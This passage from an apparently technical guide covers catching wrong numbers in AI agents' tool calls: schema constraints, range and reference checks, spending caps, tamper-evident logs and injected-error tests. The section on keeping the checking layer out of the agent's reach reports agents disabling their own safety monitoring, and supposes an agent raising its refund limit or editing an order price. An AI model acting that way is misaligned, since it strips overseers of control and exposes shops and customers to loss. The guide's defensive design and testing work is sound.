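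A schema constraint adds little when a tool call already has the right form. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured tool calls from four model families and found that the schema did not improve correctness for Llama and Mistral, whose output was already valid. A list of permitted values doesn't guarantee the right value either. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) includes a failed call whose value was on the permitted list but wasn't the expected one. An agent can likewise choose Australian dollars when it should have chosen US dollars, if both are on the list.

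Constraints can even make the values worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 requests into calendar entries, first with the format described only in the prompt and then with the schema enforced.

| Method | Valid form | Correct entries | Entries with only the duration wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format described in the prompt | 100% | 183 (91.5%) | 8 |
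| Schema enforced | 100% | 96 (48.0%) | 102 |

In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry, with everything else correct. A range check would probably accept this, because some meetings last three hours. Comparing the entry's duration with the one requested would catch the error.

Ray argues that a small model has little capacity to follow a format and solve a problem at the same time, but that doesn't explain why nearly all the damage was to one field. The effect also isn't universal. A model with 3 billion parameters lost 15.3 points of accuracy on a different set of tasks, but SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with a schema. Large commercial models probably lose much less accuracy, if any.

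Ray recommends letting the model solve the task freely and having software package the answer afterwards. The packaged version also scored 91.5%, but it reused the answers from the first method, so this only confirms that packaging didn't lower the score. A developer who runs a small model on a phone or a private server should compare both methods before turning on strict mode.

### Agreement across rewritten numbers

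Another possible check is to ask the model the same question several times, with the numbers written differently, and treat disagreement as a warning. If the model gives different answers for 0.5 metres and 50 centimetres, at least one answer is wrong.

Atta-Duncan tested this with three methods, using five models and 120 problems. Each method made three calls per problem and took the majority answer. The first repeated the same wording, the second rephrased the text but kept the numbers as they were, and the third rewrote the numbers as fractions, percentages or smaller units. The second and third methods each produced 1,200 decisions.

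| Method | Decisions with any disagreement | Real errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten numbers | 122 | 1 | 121 |
| Rephrased text | 15 | 0 or 1 | At least 14 |

The experiment did not support the hypothesis that rewriting numbers would beat both of the other methods. It separated right answers from wrong ones no better than rephrasing the text did, and it produced disagreements roughly eight times as often. Even the one useful flag depended on which answer the program used when all three differed.

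The test was too easy to rank the methods. Every unanimous answer was correct, so a better method had almost no errors left to catch. Atta-Duncan also counted a disagreement as a false alarm if the final answer was right, even when one of the three calls had made a real conversion error. An agent that makes only one call has no majority vote to correct such an error.

The method still produces many false alarms. At the same rate, 10,000 payments a day would produce about 1,000, compared with about 14 from a size limit set three standard deviations above the median. The method also triples the number of model calls. If the developer knows the conversion, ordinary code can do it once, correctly.

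### Three calls, step by step

The table follows three wrong numbers through the procedure. The limits for the gift and the thermostat are examples.

| Step | Refund | Lobstar Wilde's gift | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the call | 450000 | About 52,439,000 | 72 |
| Correct number | 4500 | About 50,000 | 22.2 |
| Parse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Unit | Cents, fixed by the tool | Tokens, fixed by the tool | Celsius, fixed by the tool |
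| Range | Refuse: $4,500 is above $450 | Refuse: at least $40,000 is above $1,000 | Refuse: 72 °C is above 35 °C |
| Reference value | Refuse: 100 times the price of the lamp | Refuse: about 1,000 times the purchase | Refuse: 50 degrees above the current setting |
| Running total | Refuse: $45 approved | Refuse: above the daily gift budget | Not needed |

After the refund fails, the agent gets a message explaining the unit. It reads the order again and sends 4500 cents, which is within the range and matches the lamp's price. The application reserves the full $45 approved for the task and sends the payment. If the agent repeats the call, the function refuses it because nothing remains of the approved total.

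The gift is harder to check because the token was only days old, so the layer may not have the reliable price that a dollar range needs. Without one, the layer should refuse the transfer. A rule that the agent must never give away more tokens than it has just bought would work without a price.

A limit also has to cover everything the agent can send, including assets that arrive unexpectedly. A budget that covered only pashpashpash's original deposit would not have applied to the tokens. The application must store the limits and the ledger outside the conversation, or restarting the session would reset the running total to zero.

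A better tool would have taken a recipient and a dollar amount, bought the tokens, and sent the recipient exactly as many as the purchase returned. The model would then have had no reason to read the balance.

The thermostat is the easiest of the three. Its range of 5 °C to 35 °C corresponds to 41 °F to 95 °F, and the two sets of numbers don't overlap. Any sensible Fahrenheit setting is too high for the Celsius field, and any sensible Celsius setting is too low for a Fahrenheit field, so the range check catches every such mix-up.

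A range check can miss a unit error. If an oven tool's Celsius field accepts 100 to 250, an agent can enter 225 from a recipe written in Fahrenheit, and the oven will heat to 225 °C, or 437 °F. A developer can find such cases in advance by converting the permitted range into the other unit and checking whether the two ranges overlap. If they do, the tool should require the unit in the call and convert the value in code. The tool layer can also compare the setting with the recipe, if the application has a copy.

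### Existing spending limits for agents

Payment services for agents have so far focused on limiting total spending. A post on longform.social describes a system from AWS, Coinbase and Stripe that lets agents pay in stablecoins through x402, a web payment standard. The user authorises a budget once per session, and payments settle in 200 milliseconds.

A session budget of $50 prevents the user from losing more than $50 in a session, but it is a much weaker check on individual amounts. If the agent normally pays 10 cents for a piece of data, the budget still allows five payments of $10, each a hundred times too large. Payments settle far too fast for anyone to cancel them. Starting a new session may also reset the budget, in which case a user who runs 20 sessions a day could lose up to $1,000 a day.

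Agentic Trading's exposure limits are weak against single wrong numbers for the same reason.

Regulators may eventually require such limits. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests capping the number or value of payments from wallets that agents control. It also suggests registering those wallets, restricting what they can pay for and escalating unusual activity. These are ideas for discussion, and the post does not settle which authority would be responsible.

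A cap in the wallet applies to every tool that draws on it, so an agent can't exceed the cap by using a second tool. But the wallet provider can't see the shop's order record, so it would allow a $200 payment that is within the cap even if the customer is owed only $45. The shop therefore still needs its own checks, with the wallet's cap as a backstop in case they fail.

### Keeping the layer out of the agent's reach

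All these checks depend on the agent being unable to change them. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 keeps a broker's controls out of its customers' hands for the same reason. An agent can remove a check without bad intentions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. An agent with access to the shop's code might raise a refund limit because it was asked to clear a backlog of complaints.

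The most important precaution is to give the payment processor's key only to the checking layer, so that the agent can't reach the processor by another route. The layer should run under a separate account, with its code, limits and ledger in storage that the agent can't write to. If the shop also uses an agent to write software, a person has to approve any change to the layer. The developer can test this arrangement by logging in with the agent's credentials and confirming that attempts to make a payment directly through the processor, edit a limit and delete a log entry all fail.

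The reference data need protection too. If the agent can edit an order, it can change the lamp's price to $4,500 and then request a matching refund. It might do this while trying to correct what it believes is a mistake in the record. The layer should use the price recorded when the customer paid.

JPMorganChase similarly argues in *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) that careful work before release must be backed by controls that operate at the moment of execution and leave complete, tamper-evident records.

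An application can make its log tamper-evident by storing with each entry a fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If anyone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate them all, so the application should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system.

Each log entry should contain enough to repeat the decision later: the original call, the parsed amount and unit, the reference value and its age, the limits in force, the result of each test and the name of anyone who approved the call. If the log records only "refused", nobody can use it to check whether a new limit would have worked better.

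### Testing with deliberate errors

The developer can use the log to test the layer before an expensive error occurs. The developer copies past calls with known correct amounts, introduces errors into the copies, and sends them through the layer with the payment tool disconnected. Someone should first check a sample of the original calls, because the log may contain unnoticed mistakes.

Here are some useful changes to the $45 lamp refund on order 88213.

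| Injected error | Amount in the altered call | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too large | $450 | Reference value |
| A hundred times too large | $4,500 | Range and reference value |
| Dollars sent as cents | $0.45 | Floor and reference value |
| Order number used as the amount | $882.13 | Range and reference value |
| Price of another item on the order | $60 | Reference value, if it comes from the right order line |
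| Old amount after a $20 credit | $45 | Reference value, if it includes the credit |
| Same refund requested again | $45 | Running total |

The tenfold error, at exactly $450, doesn't exceed the hard limit, so without a reference value the layer only holds it for an operator. The developer should therefore count allowed, held and refused calls separately, because a held call isn't a caught error until the operator rejects it.

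The developer should report a separate catch rate for each error factor, because a single overall rate would leave out the most useful information. Suppose an agent's errors are split evenly between factors of 10, 100 and 1,000, roughly as Mistral Small 4's unit errors were, and all make the amount too large. A limit that catches 84% of the tenfold errors and practically all the larger ones then has an overall rate of about 95%, even though it misses about one tenfold error in six. The developer should also include factors below one and small factors such as 2 and 2.2.

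The same report has to include false alarms, which the developer measures by sending unaltered calls through the layer. This takes more data than measuring catches. If the layer catches all 300 injected errors in a test, its true miss rate is probably below 1%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 0.135%, a test with 1,000 correct calls has about a 26% chance of producing no false alarms. With 10,000 calls, the developer can expect about 14 and will usually see between 6 and 21.

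The scoring must compare numbers as numbers. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) removed full stops, commas and hyphens before comparing extracted values, which is sensible for a company name such as "TechCorp Inc." For amounts of money, the same rule would treat "45.00" and "4500" as equal, and would match a refund of 45 with a charge of −45. For function calls, the study scored whether the model chose the right function and included the required arguments, but not whether the argument values were correct. A test copied from it would therefore give full marks to a refund of $4,500 when the correct amount was $45.

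Ray distinguishes malformed calls from well-formed calls with wrong values. Asking the model to try again often fixes a malformed call, but it doesn't help with wrong values because the software detects no error that would trigger a retry.

Injecting errors into the finished call tests only the tool layer and can make it look better than it is. The reference value stays correct in such a test, but in real use it may come from the same misread invoice as the value in the call, so the check could miss the error. The developer should therefore put some errors into the sources instead, for example by changing a price in an invoice, returning part of a balance or giving the agent an old version of a record. These cases require running the whole agent again, which costs more, so a few hundred may have to be enough.

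The last group of tests varies the conditions instead of the amounts. The developer disconnects the order record, sends two refunds at the same instant, restarts the agent halfway through a task, and delays a reply until the application retries. In the first test, the layer should refuse every call that needs the record. In the others, the customer should receive $45 exactly once.
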